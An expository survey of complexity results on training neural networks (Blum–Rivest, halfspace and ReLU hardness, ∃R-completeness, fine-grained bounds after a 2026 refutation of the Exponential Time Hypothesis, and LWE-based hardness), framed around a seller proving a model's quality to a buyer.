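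Training can still be easy if the learner may return a different kind of network. Blum and Rivest show that training is NP-complete when the output neuron computes the XOR of the two hidden neurons and the inputs may take three values. The XOR of two halfspaces depends only on the sign of a product of two linear functions, which is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs. So one threshold neuron that receives the inputs and all their pairwise products can fit the same data. Linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time by solving a system of linear inequalities. For 100 inputs, this neuron, which only an improper prover could send, has about 5,000 weights, compared with about 200 in the original hidden layer.

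### One threshold neuron with noisy labels

Finding a halfspace that fits a sample perfectly, when one exists, is easy because each example is a linear inequality in the weights. When none exists, finding the halfspace with the fewest errors is NP-hard, a result that Bhattacharyya and colleagues trace to Johnson and Preparata in 1978. The strongest hardness bound before 2006 ruled out only coming within a factor of 85/84 of the best accuracy, so a prover might still have guaranteed 97% accuracy when the best halfspace had 99%.

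*New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* (Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues, 2006) showed that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that labels 51% of a sample correctly, even if some halfspace labels 99% correctly. The same holds with any constant below 100% in place of 99% and any constant above 50% in place of 51%. Guruswami and Raghavendra independently proved the same result, and their version also holds when all inputs are zeros and ones. The result cannot be improved much, because always giving the more common label is correct on at least half the sample.

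Feldman and colleagues prove that, for systems of linear equations over the real numbers, it is NP-hard to tell a system in which some assignment satisfies almost all equations from one in which every assignment satisfies only a small share. In simplified form, they then turn each equation a·x = b into two examples, one requiring a·x − b to be above −t and the other requiring it to be below t, for a small t. An assignment that solves the equation gets both examples right, while one that misses by more than t in either direction gets exactly one right. An assignment that misses almost all the equations by more than t is therefore right on about half of the examples.

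Bhattacharyya and colleagues illustrate another way to hide a good halfspace. They draw an example by tossing a coin for the label b (+1 or −1), setting every input to b·η for some tiny η, and then replacing each input, with a small probability, by Gaussian noise. With 1,000 inputs and a noise probability of 1%, a halfspace that looks at the sign of one input is right 99.5% of the time. A halfspace that adds up all the inputs is right only about half the time, because the sum includes about ten noisy inputs that outweigh the signal. To beat guessing by a fixed margin, a halfspace must put a substantial share of its weight on a single input. In the full reduction, the position of that input encodes part of a solution to a hard constraint problem.

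Using an extended version of this test, the same authors prove that the problem remains NP-hard if the learner may output a polynomial threshold of any constant degree, a classifier that uses the sign of a polynomial in the inputs. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, prove that finding a halfspace that beats guessing is NP-hard even when the data are simple enough for a single conjunction, an AND of some inputs or their negations, to fit almost all the examples.

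These gaps are wide enough to affect an ordinary buyer. A proper protocol that covers every distribution has no efficient honest prover, even when ε is 45 percentage points. No constant slack α is enough either, because the problem stays hard even when the best halfspace's loss is an arbitrarily small constant.

The same approach probably cannot rule out every improper learner. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite a result of Applebaum, Barak and Xiao that proving hardness for learners with arbitrary outputs, using only standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, would take a major advance in complexity theory. Known hardness results for such learners use average-case or cryptographic assumptions.

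### One ReLU, two ReLUs and more

Blum and Rivest left open whether their theorem extends to neurons with continuous outputs. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995) gave the first hardness result for a three-neuron network of this kind in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) gave the sharpest results for the ReLU in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*. Their networks output a sum of k ReLUs, each with a coefficient of +1 or −1. The labels are real numbers, and the loss is the average squared difference between output and label.

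Training a single ReLU is NP-hard. The proof uses set cover, which asks for the fewest subsets from a list that together contain every element of a given set. The ReLU has one weight wᵢ for each subset, intended to be −1 if we pick the subset and 0 if we don't. Each element contributes an example that requires

max(0, 1 + Σ wᵢ) = 0,

where the sum runs over the subsets that contain the element. Picking at least one of them satisfies it. Each subset contributes an example that requires max(0, γ + wᵢ) = γ for a tiny γ. Picking the subset violates this requirement and adds γ² to the total squared error, while an uncovered element adds almost 1. The lowest possible total is therefore γ² times the size of the smallest cover. (Two further examples fix the constants 1 and γ, which the ReLU must store in weights of its own.)

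Goel and colleagues prove that, with n inputs and m examples, it is also NP-hard to approximate the lowest squared error within a factor of (nm)^(1/poly log log(nm)). This factor grows faster than any power of log(nm), though more slowly than any fixed power of nm, so the problem is again NP-hard for any constant slack α. Instead of set cover, they use the harder problem of finding the fewest inputs that must be true for a circuit of AND and OR gates to output true.

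However, the losses in these samples are very small. With 100 subsets, γ is 10⁻⁶ and γ² is 10⁻¹², so a buyer with ε at 0.01 would not notice the difference between a good cover and a bad one. The theorem rules out a prover whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε, because γ² shrinks only polynomially as the problem grows, but it does not settle how much running time a fixed ε requires.

Training a single ReLU is a linear program if some weight vector w fits every label exactly. An example with a positive label y requires w·x = y, and one with label 0 requires w·x ≤ 0, both linear in w. This fails with two ReLUs, because a label gives only the sum of their outputs, not which of them is active. Goel and colleagues prove that for every constant k ≥ 2, training k ReLUs is NP-hard even when some setting of the weights fits the sample perfectly.

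Set splitting again shows why training is hard for two ReLUs. In a reduction that Goel and colleagues take from Vu, each ReLU stands for one part of the split. The elements 1, 2 and 3 with the subsets {1,2} and {2,3} now give five examples: 100, 010 and 001 with label 1, and 110 and 011 with label 0. If both coefficients are +1, the weights (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1) fit all five. With these coefficients, the label 1 on any element's point forces at least one ReLU to give that element a positive weight. The label 0 on a subset's point forces the subset's weights to sum to at most zero in each ReLU, so they cannot all be positive in the same one. Assigning each element to a ReLU that gives it a positive weight therefore produces a valid split. The same construction with k ReLUs encodes a split into k parts, and Goel and colleagues add examples that force all coefficients to be +1.

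### Two inputs

All these reductions need high-dimensional inputs. Froese and Hertrich (2024), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, prove that training is NP-hard even with two-dimensional inputs, and even when the task is only to decide whether a perfect fit exists. The number of ReLUs in this result grows with the size of the problem.

The proof reduces from the problem of finding an assignment that makes exactly one variable true in each clause of a formula with three variables per clause. It uses levees, which are functions on the plane that equal 1 along a straight strip and drop steeply to 0 on both sides. Each levee takes four ReLUs. To fit a cluster of data points, the network must include a levee through the cluster, and the levee's strip can have only one of a few slopes. Each variable gets a cluster with two possible slopes, for true and false, and each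 clause gets a cluster with three, one for each variable that could be the true one.

The remaining data points make the choices agree. A point with label 1 lies where the levee for "this clause picks variable v" would cross the levee for "v is false". The values of levees add where they cross, so exactly one of the two must pass through the point. The "false" levee is therefore absent, making v true, exactly when the clause picks v. A formula with three clauses and five variables becomes a sample of 279 points in the plane for a network of 32 ReLUs.

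*NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the exact minimum number of hidden neurons in a two-hidden-layer ReLU network is NP-hard, even with one-dimensional input.

Training takes polynomial time if both the number of inputs n and the number of ReLUs k are constants. Megiddo proved the corresponding fact for separating points with hyperplanes. For ReLUs and a convex loss, such as squared error, Froese and Hertrich cite an algorithm by Arora and colleagues that takes about 2ᵏ·m^(nk) steps for m examples, times a polynomial in the length of the input. Each ReLU divides the examples by a hyperplane into those where it is active and those where it outputs zero, and there are about mⁿ ways to do this. The algorithm tries every combination of these divisions for all k ReLUs. Once the active ReLUs are known for each example, the network's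 output is linear in the weights, and the remaining problem is convex and easy to solve. For 1,000 examples, two inputs and four ReLUs, this comes to more than 10²⁵ steps, so the algorithm is impractical even for a network this small.

Both n and k appear in the exponent of m, and parameterized complexity studies whether an algorithm can avoid this. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) for the parameter n if some algorithm solves it in f(n) steps times a polynomial in the input size, where the polynomial's degree does not depend on n. The function f may grow very fast. With ten inputs and 1,000 examples, f(10)·m² is a million times f(10), while m¹⁰ is 10³⁰. The class W[1] contains every FPT problem and, most experts believe, some problems that are not FPT. A typical W[1]-hard problem is to decide whether a graph has k vertices that are all joined to one another, with k as the parameter.

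Froese and Hertrich prove that training four ReLUs to zero error is W[1]-hard with the number of inputs as the parameter. Two parallel ReLUs with opposite coefficients make a ramp from 0 to 1, so four ReLUs make two ramps. Deciding whether these ramps can fit a suitable sample amounts to deciding whether two hyperplanes can separate two sets of points, which is W[1]-hard. The same result holds for two threshold neurons. If a perfect fit isn't required, training is W[1]-hard even for one ReLU or one threshold neuron.

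The paper also used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that the exponent of m must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, but that bound has been unsupported since October 2026. The W[1]-hardness reduction does not use the hypothesis. However, the belief that W[1] is larger than FPT used to follow from the hypothesis and is now a separate conjecture.

### Weights that may have no short description

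If training were NP-complete, a prover who found good weights could write them down, and a verifier could check them in polynomial time. This is in doubt when the weights are exact real numbers. *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* (Abrahamsen and colleagues) and *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is existsR-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) show that training is complete for ∃R, the existential theory of the reals, which means that it is in this class and is as hard as any problem in it. The class contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. The second paper shows that training is ∃R-complete even for fully connected networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs.

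∃R contains NP and is probably larger. A solution to an NP problem can be written as a short string, but a solution to a polynomial system is a list of real numbers. For example, x² = 2 has small coefficients, yet no finite decimal gives its solutions exactly, and larger systems can have solutions that are much harder to describe. If ∃R is larger than NP, training with real weights is not in NP, and a prover could not always prove that a network with a given loss exists by sending its weights.

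Computers store weights with a finite number of bits, which brings the problem back into NP for ReLUs. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) allows only rational weights whose length in bits is polynomial in the size of the problem. Training ReLU networks of any depth is then NP-complete, and both checking a proposed set of weights and computing an exact gradient take polynomial time. A prover can therefore send the weights of such a network and have their loss checked, though finding the weights is hard. In deep networks whose neurons apply a polynomial such as x², the same problem is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. Squaring 2 through 100 layers gives a number with about 2¹⁰⁰ binary digits, so a verifier could not write down the network's exact output. Rounding after every layer removes this difficulty.

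### What remains for a prover asked for the optimum

The remaining tractable cases are narrow. Judd gives a polynomial-time algorithm for shallow networks whose outputs depend on the inputs in a sufficiently tree-like pattern. Froese and Hertrich give an algorithm that runs in 2^O(k²n) time, up to a polynomial factor, when a perfect fit exists and all the coefficients are +1, which makes the network's output a convex function. This case is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in n and k together.

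Training is also easy if the network has at least as many ReLUs as the sample has examples, since it can then fit any labels exactly (as long as identical inputs have identical labels). But this doesn't help a buyer estimate L(H). Such a network would reach zero loss on the sample even if the labels were random, so the minimum on the sample gives no information about the minimum on the distribution. To estimate L(H), the buyer needs more examples than the VC dimension of the class, which is at least the number of ReLUs, so this easy case no longer applies.

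A protocol that requires the prover to return the exact optimum on an arbitrary sample has no efficient honest prover for three threshold neurons, two ReLUs, or one neuron with noisy labels. The protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues in which the prover fills in missing labels has the same limitation, because it relies on empirical risk minimization. An honest prover may well find the optimum on the sample it receives, but the protocol's designer cannot guarantee this for every sample, as completeness over all distributions requires.

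The hard samples look nothing like data that anyone collects. Goel and colleagues call their own training sets "pathological" because they built them to encode combinatorial problems. In the Blum-Rivest sample for 100 elements, a quarter of the points have at most one coordinate equal to 1, whereas a uniformly random string of 100 bits has at most one 1 with probability about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. The levee construction places its points at exact positions on a few lines in the plane, where Gaussian inputs fall with probability zero. As far as anyone knows, a hospital's scans do not encode a set-splitting problem, and NP-hardness gives no evidence about how hard it is to fit them.

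## The running time that a given accuracy costs, and the option of a larger model

A buyer who sets ε at 0.1 does not need the exact optimum, and the NP-hardness proof for a single ReLU does not establish how long an honest prover would need for a fixed ε. Goel and colleagues study this question for the sums of k ReLUs from the previous section, again under squared loss. They assume that every input and every ReLU's weight vector has length at most 1. Without such a limit, a fixed ε would mean little, because multiplying all inputs and labels by 1,000 multiplies the squared errors by a million.

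### Training to within ε

Their algorithm finds a network in the class whose loss is within ε of the lowest. Its running time is 2^O(k⁵/ε²) times a polynomial in the number of inputs n and the number of examples m.

The algorithm draws a sample of m examples, where m is about k⁴/ε². Because inputs and weights are bounded, the loss of every network in the class on this sample is close to its true loss, however large n is. Like the algorithm of Arora and colleagues in the previous section, it then guesses which ReLUs are active on which examples and solves the convex problem that remains. Arora and colleagues' algorithm tries only the patterns that hyperplanes can produce, about mⁿ for each ReLU. Goel and colleagues try all 2ᵐ patterns, which is faster when the sample is small and the inputs have many dimensions.

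If ε is 0.1 and we ignore constants, one ReLU requires 100 examples and 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) guesses. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ guesses per second would take 40,000 years. Five ReLUs require 62,500 examples and 2^312,500 guesses, a number with about 94,000 digits. An ε of 0.1 is a modest target, because a single ReLU in this setting outputs values between 0 and 1, and a squared loss of 0.1 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.3.

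A grid search is faster when there are few inputs. With n inputs, the prover can try a set of about (3/ε)ⁿ weight vectors that includes one within ε of every possible weight vector. For ε = 0.1 that is about 30ⁿ vectors, which is below 2¹⁰⁰ for up to 20 inputs.

For constant ε and k, a prover can find a near-optimal network in time polynomial in n and m. With one ReLU, this holds even if ε shrinks with n, as long as it shrinks no faster than about 1/√(log n). But such a prover is not efficient by the definition of Goldwasser and colleagues, who require time polynomial in 1/ε. The figure of 40,000 years is a good reason to require this.

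If some network in the class fits every label, the time falls to 2^O(k³/ε), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For one ReLU it is polynomial, by linear programming. Five ReLUs at ε = 0.1 still need 2^1,250 steps, even without the logarithmic factors. A perfect fit helps because small deviations from it add very little squared error. If the best network outputs 0.05 on some input and another outputs 0.04, the second network's squared error is only 0.0001 higher when the label is 0.05. When the label is 1, the errors are 0.9025 and 0.9216, a difference of about 0.019. The prover can therefore miss the best network's outputs by about √ε when a perfect fit exists, but in general it has to match them to within about ε.

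### Two lower bounds and their hypotheses

Goel and colleagues also gave evidence that neither exponent's dependence on ε can improve. For one ReLU with arbitrary labels, they ruled out any algorithm that works for all ε and runs in time 2^o(1/ε²) times a polynomial. For any constant number of ReLUs, two or more, with perfect labels, they ruled out a running time of 2^o(1/ε) times a polynomial. Each result assumed a hypothesis stronger than P ≠ NP.

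The first proof starts from the Densest Subgraph problem, which asks for κ vertices of a graph with as many edges among them as possible. The ReLU has one weight for each vertex, and the intended solution puts 1/√κ on the chosen vertices and 0 on the rest, so that the weight vector has length 1. Each vertex v contributes an example on which the ReLU computes

max(0, w_v − 1/(2√κ)),

with label 1. The total error on these examples is lowest when κ of the weights equal 1/√κ. Each edge between u and v contributes another example with label 1, on which the output is half of

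max(0, w_u + w_v − 1.75/√κ).

This is positive only if both endpoints are among the chosen vertices, so each edge within the chosen set lowers the loss. All the labels are far above anything the ReLU can output, as in the second case of the numerical example, so small changes in the output have a relatively large effect on the loss.

The lowest loss differs by about 1/√N depending on whether a graph with N vertices contains a dense set of κ vertices. If ε is set to this difference, 1/ε² is about N, so a training algorithm that took 2^o(1/ε²) steps would solve the graph problem in 2^o(N) steps. Goel and colleagues introduced the hypothesis that this is impossible. Under their hypothesis, for every constant C there are a degree limit d and a δ > 0 such that no algorithm taking 2^(δN) steps can distinguish two kinds of graph in which every vertex has at most d edges. In the first kind, some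 set of κ vertices has at least ℓ edges among them, and in the second, every set of κ vertices has fewer than ℓ/C.

The second proof reuses the set-splitting construction for two or more ReLUs. Because the length of the weight vectors is limited, the labels must shrink from 1 to about 1/√N when there are N elements, so each example the network gets wrong adds only about 1/N to the total squared error. The proof assumes Gap-ETH, the conjecture that no algorithm taking 2^o(n) steps can tell satisfiable formulas with n variables from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a fixed share of the clauses. Under Gap-ETH, it takes 2^Ω(N) steps to tell whether a valid split exists or every split fails on a constant share of the subsets. Setting ε to about 1/N gives a lower bound of 2^Ω(1/ε) steps.

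In both constructions, ε shrinks as the problem grows. Goel and colleagues extend the first bound to cases where ε shrinks more slowly by adding inputs that are always zero, which increases n without changing the problem. They cannot extend it to a constant ε, because their own algorithm runs in polynomial time when ε is constant.

### What fell with the Exponential Time Hypothesis

According to Computational Complexity, the algorithm OpenAI announced in October 2026 decides 3-SAT with n variables in 2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)) steps, times a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes the exponential time hypothesis. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm with no human input, and the proof has been formalized in the proof checker Lean.

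An algorithm that decides exactly whether a formula is satisfiable can also tell satisfiable formulas from those that are far from satisfiable. Gap-ETH therefore implies the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, so is Gap-ETH. *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (Manurangsi, 2016), revised within days of the announcement, now describes both as false. Pasin Manurangsi also helped prove the training bounds.

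The new algorithms also refute the Densest Subgraph hypothesis, although it is not stated in terms of 3-SAT and Goel and colleagues wrote that refuting it "will require a breakthrough in current algorithms" for the problem. The following argument does not come from the papers discussed here. Take a graph with N vertices and at most d edges at each vertex, and give each vertex a true-or-false variable that marks it as chosen. A circuit can check whether exactly κ vertices are chosen and whether at least ℓ edges have both endpoints chosen. It needs two counters and one AND gate for each edge, of which there are at most dN/2. The number of gates in a counter is proportional to the number of bits it counts. Adding one variable and a few clauses for each gate turns the circuit into a 3-SAT formula, which for d = 10 has fewer than 40 variables per vertex. Since d is a constant, the number of variables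 is proportional to N, and the new algorithms solve the formula in 2^o(N) steps. This finds the exact answer, whereas the hypothesis was that even a rough approximation takes 2^(δN) steps.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) notes that a similar translation through circuits refutes another hypothesis, about satisfying as many clauses as possible in a sparse formula.

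Both lower bounds for training have therefore lost their support, but they may still be true. The reductions only turn a fast training algorithm into a fast algorithm for problems about formulas or graphs, so they don't show how to use the new 3-SAT algorithms to train faster.

The NP-hardness results of the previous section do not use either hypothesis, so they still hold. The new algorithms also do not speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow points out on the Computational Complexity blog that they give no faster algorithms for Subset Sum or the Traveling Salesman problem, because translating those problems into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

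### The Satisfiability Hypothesis as a replacement

Many other lower bounds lost their basis at the same time, and most need only a small repair. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt conjectured in 1990. SH is the conjecture that, for every constant c > 0, no algorithm decides the satisfiability of formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−c)) steps. Brunner and colleagues prove SH equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT, with the number of variables n in place of L. The new algorithms leave SH open because they save only a factor of about √(log n)/log log n in the exponent, which grows more slowly than any power of n.

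Proofs that assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis also work under SH, with slightly smaller exponents. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with s variables and clauses into an instance of size N, where N is at most about sᵇ. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would rule out algorithms that take 2^o(N^(1/b)) steps, and SH rules out algorithms that take 2^(N^(1/b − c)) steps for every c > 0. With b = 1, c = 0.01 and N = 1,000, the exponent drops from 1,000 to about 933.

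Brunner and colleagues list about twenty bounds that still hold in this form, for problems such as vertex cover and graph colouring, but none for training a network. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers other bounds from the assumption that W[1] is larger than FPT, but the paper's tables do not include training either.

Repairing the bound for training with perfect labels looks routine. Brunner and colleagues, following Manurangsi, show that under SH no algorithm solves the gap version of 3-SAT with m clauses in 2^(m^(1−c)) steps. If this result replaces Gap-ETH in the set-splitting argument, training two or more ReLUs should be impossible in 2^((1/ε)^(1−c)) steps times a polynomial, for every c > 0. The bound for one ReLU with arbitrary labels is harder to recover. Its proof requires Densest Subgraph to be hard to approximate within every constant factor,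 and Manurangsi notes that nobody has proved NP-hardness for even one constant factor.

There is a different possible replacement for Froese and Hertrich's bound on how the exponent of m must grow with the number of inputs. Molter describes Stefan Szeider's proposal to assume directly that a certain clique problem on a k × k grid has no faster algorithm. This would restore the older result that finding k mutually joined vertices among n takes time n to a power proportional to k. Bounds like Froese and Hertrich's usually start from that result.

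### Astronomical crossover sizes

The refutation makes no practical difference to a prover. Ignoring constants, the new exponent is n multiplied by log log n/√(log n). This factor is still 0.97 at a million variables and 0.32 at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ variables, which is far more variables than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 2²⁶⁶).

The new algorithms also have very large constants. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm in the main text of OpenAI's paper is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A second version in an appendix is an exhaustive search below 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Majdoddin compares Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier ones. On formulas with as many clauses as variables, it becomes faster at about 2^33,858 clauses, or 2^420 with Majdoddin's improvements. On general 3-SAT, even the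 improved algorithm is estimated to become faster only at 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables. Majdoddin also proves, under a simplified cost model, that a broad class of algorithms built on the same plan cannot beat the earlier ones on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, so better constants would not be enough to make them practical. A prover that used the new algorithms, which count solutions as well as find them, would be faster only at sizes like these.

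### Answering with a different kind of model

So far the prover has had to return a network from H. If the buyer accepts any model whose loss is at most L(H) + ε, the prover can use an improper algorithm, which may return a model outside H. For one ReLU, Goel and colleagues cite such an algorithm from an earlier paper. Its running time is 2^O(1/ε) times a polynomial in n, on any distribution, with inputs and weights of length at most 1. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the exponential factor is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

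The algorithm replaces the ReLU with a polynomial. For z between −1 and 1, a polynomial of degree about 1/ε stays within ε of max(0, z). Substituting w·x for z gives a weighted sum of products of the inputs. The prover can choose the weights of this sum freely instead of deriving them from w, which makes finding the best ones a convex problem. For 1,000 inputs and degree 10, there are about 3 × 10²³ such products, too many to write down, but the kernel method needs only one number for each pair of training examples, computed from their inner product. The resulting model compares a new input with each stored training example and outputs a weighted sum of the results, a function that no single ReLU computes in general.

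The method extends to k ReLUs, taking 2^O(√k/ε) steps, if the squares of their coefficients sum to at most 1. For five ReLUs and ε = 0.1, that is about 2²², or five million, steps. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 2^312,500, which is for coefficients of +1 and −1. Those coefficients allow larger outputs, which makes the same ε stricter.

Goel and colleagues combined the 2^O(1/ε) algorithm with their 2^Ω(1/ε²) lower bound for proper learners to obtain the first separation between proper and improper learning of a ReLU. The lower bound relied on the Densest Subgraph hypothesis, so the separation is no longer proven. The gap between the two algorithms' running times remains, though a better proper algorithm might close it. For other classes, such as ORs of three ANDs, NP-hardness still separates proper from improper learning.

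### Answering with a larger network

The prover might also return a network of the usual kind with many more neurons than the members of H. Training can then be easy because each additional ReLU can correct one example without disturbing those before it. Suppose three inputs lie at positions 1, 2 and 3 along some direction and have labels 0, 1 and 0. The function

max(0, t − 1) − 2·max(0, t − 2)

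fits them all. The first ReLU raises the output at position 2 to the right value and overshoots at position 3, where the second ReLU brings it back down without affecting position 2. The same procedure fits any m distinct inputs with fewer than m ReLUs and one constant, and requires no search.

Since this procedure would fit random labels too, the prover needs enough neurons to make training easy, and enough examples or small enough weights for the loss on the sample to reflect the true loss. Small weights can ensure this even in a very wide network. In the bounded setting above, the number of examples needed did not depend on the number of inputs. One simple method is to choose the hidden neurons' weights at random, leave them fixed and train only the output coefficients. Squared loss is convex in these coefficients, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Goel and colleagues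 suggest that learning small networks efficiently may require a larger network of some kind, and they stress that their NP-hardness results concern networks with far fewer neurons than examples.

A larger model helps only if the benchmark is still the best small network. If the best network with five ReLUs has 10% loss, a network with 5,000 ReLUs and 11% loss satisfies a buyer who asked for a loss within 2 percentage points of that. If the buyer instead compares the larger network with the best network of its own size, the prover again faces a proper learning problem, and a larger one. The buyer also has to run the larger model on every input.

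### Why NP-hardness seldom applies to an improper prover

The NP-hardness proofs of the previous section place all the probability on a short list of points, which an improper learner can memorize. If the 407 points of the larger Blum-Rivest sample are equally likely, a learner needs about 2,700 random draws on average to see them all, and a table of their labels is then a perfect model. With noisy labels, the table can store the more common label at each point. A hardness proof for improper learners has to spread the data over too many inputs to memorize or limit the number of examples.

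Spreading out the data runs into the barrier that Applebaum, Barak and Xiao found. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) states it precisely. Suppose a standard reduction, one that fixes all its calls to the learner in advance, proved that a class has no efficient improper learner unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently. Then the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a sequence of classes, each containing the one before, that starts with P and NP and adds a layer of "for all" or "there exists" at each level. Most complexity theorists expect its levels to be distinct. The barrier arises because a learner only has to do well on random examples, while NP-hardness concerns the hardest formulas.

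Blanc and colleagues instead limit the number of examples. Their class has one function for each formula φ with n variables. They encode the first satisfying assignment of φ in alphabetical order (or all zeros if there is none) with an error-correcting code, so that a mostly correct copy of the encoding is enough to recover the assignment. The function for φ takes a formula and a position i as input. If the formula is φ, it outputs bit i of the encoded assignment, and otherwise it outputs 0.

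This class has VC dimension 1, so a few examples contain enough information to learn it. One example that contains φ reveals the formula, and a learner can then find the assignment by brute force, which is slow. With on the order of n examples, a learner has most of the encoded bits, so it can quickly produce an accurate model without brute force.

A learner that was fast with only about log n examples could be used to solve satisfiability. Given a formula φ, one draws that many random positions in an encoded satisfying assignment, guesses the bits there as labels, and runs the learner on the result. If φ is satisfiable, the correct guess leads the learner to return a model that gets most of the encoded bits right. Decoding them yields a satisfying assignment, which can be checked by substituting it into φ. One can try every guess because their number, 2 to the power of a multiple of log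 n, is polynomial in n. With 20 examples there are about a million. The learner's model can take any form that runs efficiently. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao's barrier does not apply because the reduction works only for learners that use few examples.

Blanc and colleagues also state a sharper version. If a randomized form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, a learner with fewer than δn examples, for some constant δ, needs 2^Ω(n) steps. This bound is now false for classes built from 3-SAT formulas. After one useful example, the slow learner can use the new 3-SAT algorithm instead of brute force, fixing the variables one at a time to find the first satisfying assignment in 2^o(n) steps.

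In PAC verification, this kind of hardness applies only if both the prover and the verifier have little data, because the learner that simulates them has both parties' examples. A company that sells trained networks normally has plenty of data, and Blanc and colleagues' class is easy to learn with on the order of n examples. When data are plentiful, the evidence against efficient improper provers comes from cryptographic and average-case assumptions. Goel and colleagues note that this hardness affects even a single ReLU if its weights may be large enough for w·x to grow with n. An improper learner that runs in time polynomial in n for every fixed ε would then also give an efficient algorithm for learning noisy parities that depend on few positions.

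## Cryptographic hardness of agnostically learning a halfspace

Suppose the buyer compares the seller's model only with the best halfspace, supplies as many examples as the seller wants, and accepts a model of any form. No agnostic learning task for a neural network class looks easier. Yet a standard cryptographic assumption rules out an efficient honest prover, because it implies that there are data on which some halfspace is almost always right but no efficient algorithm finds a model of any kind that does noticeably better than guessing. The NP-hardness results do not establish this, since they only cover provers that must return a halfspace or a similarly restricted classifier.

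### Why the assumption has to concern random instances

A hardness proof that covers every kind of model a learner might output needs examples whose labels some halfspace predicts well but no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. No model can predict coin flips, so any model that beats chance on the examples would distinguish their labels from coin flips, whether it is a halfspace, a lookup table or a very large network.

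The learner sees random draws, but P ≠ NP concerns only the hardest instances, so a proof that learning is hard has to start from a problem that is hard on random instances. Servedio notes that these average-case assumptions are sometimes called cryptographic. Encryption also needs problems that are hard on average, because an attacker must fail on a randomly chosen key.

### Learning with Errors

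Learning with Errors (LWE) extends the noisy parities of the earlier section from arithmetic modulo 2 to arithmetic modulo a larger number q. The secret s is a list of n numbers modulo q. Each example consists of a uniformly random vector x and the label

y = s·x + e mod q,

where e is a small random error. The problem is to tell such examples from ones whose labels are uniformly random.

A toy instance has q = 11, n = 2 and the secret (3, 5):

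| x | s·x mod 11 | Error | Label y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 7) | 8 | +1 | 9 |
| (4, 1) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (9, 6) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| (5, 10) | 10 | +1 | 0 |

Without the errors, the first two equations would determine the secret. Solving them with the noisy labels gives the wrong secret, (0, 6), which predicts 3 and 5 for the last two examples instead of 1 and 0. With only 121 possible secrets, one can try them all and keep those whose predictions are all within 1 of the labels. A wrong candidate passes this test on one equation with probability 3/11, so ten equations almost certainly leave only the true secret, or none if the labels are random. With 500 unknowns there would be more than 10⁵²⁰ candidates, and nobody knows a polynomial-time alternative to this search.

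The average-case hardness of LWE follows from a worst-case assumption about lattices, a kind of support that noisy parities lack. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of n given vectors, like the corners of a slanted grid. The Gap Shortest Vector Problem asks whether the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice has length at most d or more than α·d, where α is some polynomial in n. Oded Regev, who introduced LWE, proved that an algorithm for random LWE instances would yield a quantum algorithm for this problem on every lattice. His result does not contradict the barrier of Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, since nobody has shown that the lattice problem is NP-hard for such large factors α.

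Halfspaces take real numbers as inputs, so Tiegel (2023), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, starts from a continuous version of LWE. The secret is now a direction w in n-dimensional space, the inputs x are Gaussian, and the label is

z = γ(w·x) + e mod 1,

where "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part and e is again a small error. In the other case, z is uniformly random between 0 and 1. The number γ determines how quickly the label cycles as the input moves along w, and the hardness results need it to be at least about 2√n. For n = 100 and γ = 20, the label completes a cycle each time the input moves by 0.05. An input with w·x = 0.53 has γ(w·x) = 10.6, so its label is close to 0.6.

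A nearly correct guess at w is of little use. At γ = 20, the periodic pattern along the guessed direction is weaker than the one along w by a factor of about 10¹⁰³ if the guess is off by 10 degrees, and by a factor of about 11 if it is off by 1 degree. A search therefore shows no detectable progress toward the right direction until it is almost there.

### From a hidden direction to a halfspace

Tiegel's reduction turns continuous LWE into a problem about halfspaces. It first creates examples with binary labels, tossing a coin for each one. On heads, it draws LWE examples until it finds one with z close to 0 and labels that input +1. On tails, it draws until it finds one with z close to 1/2 and labels that input −1. It then discards z.

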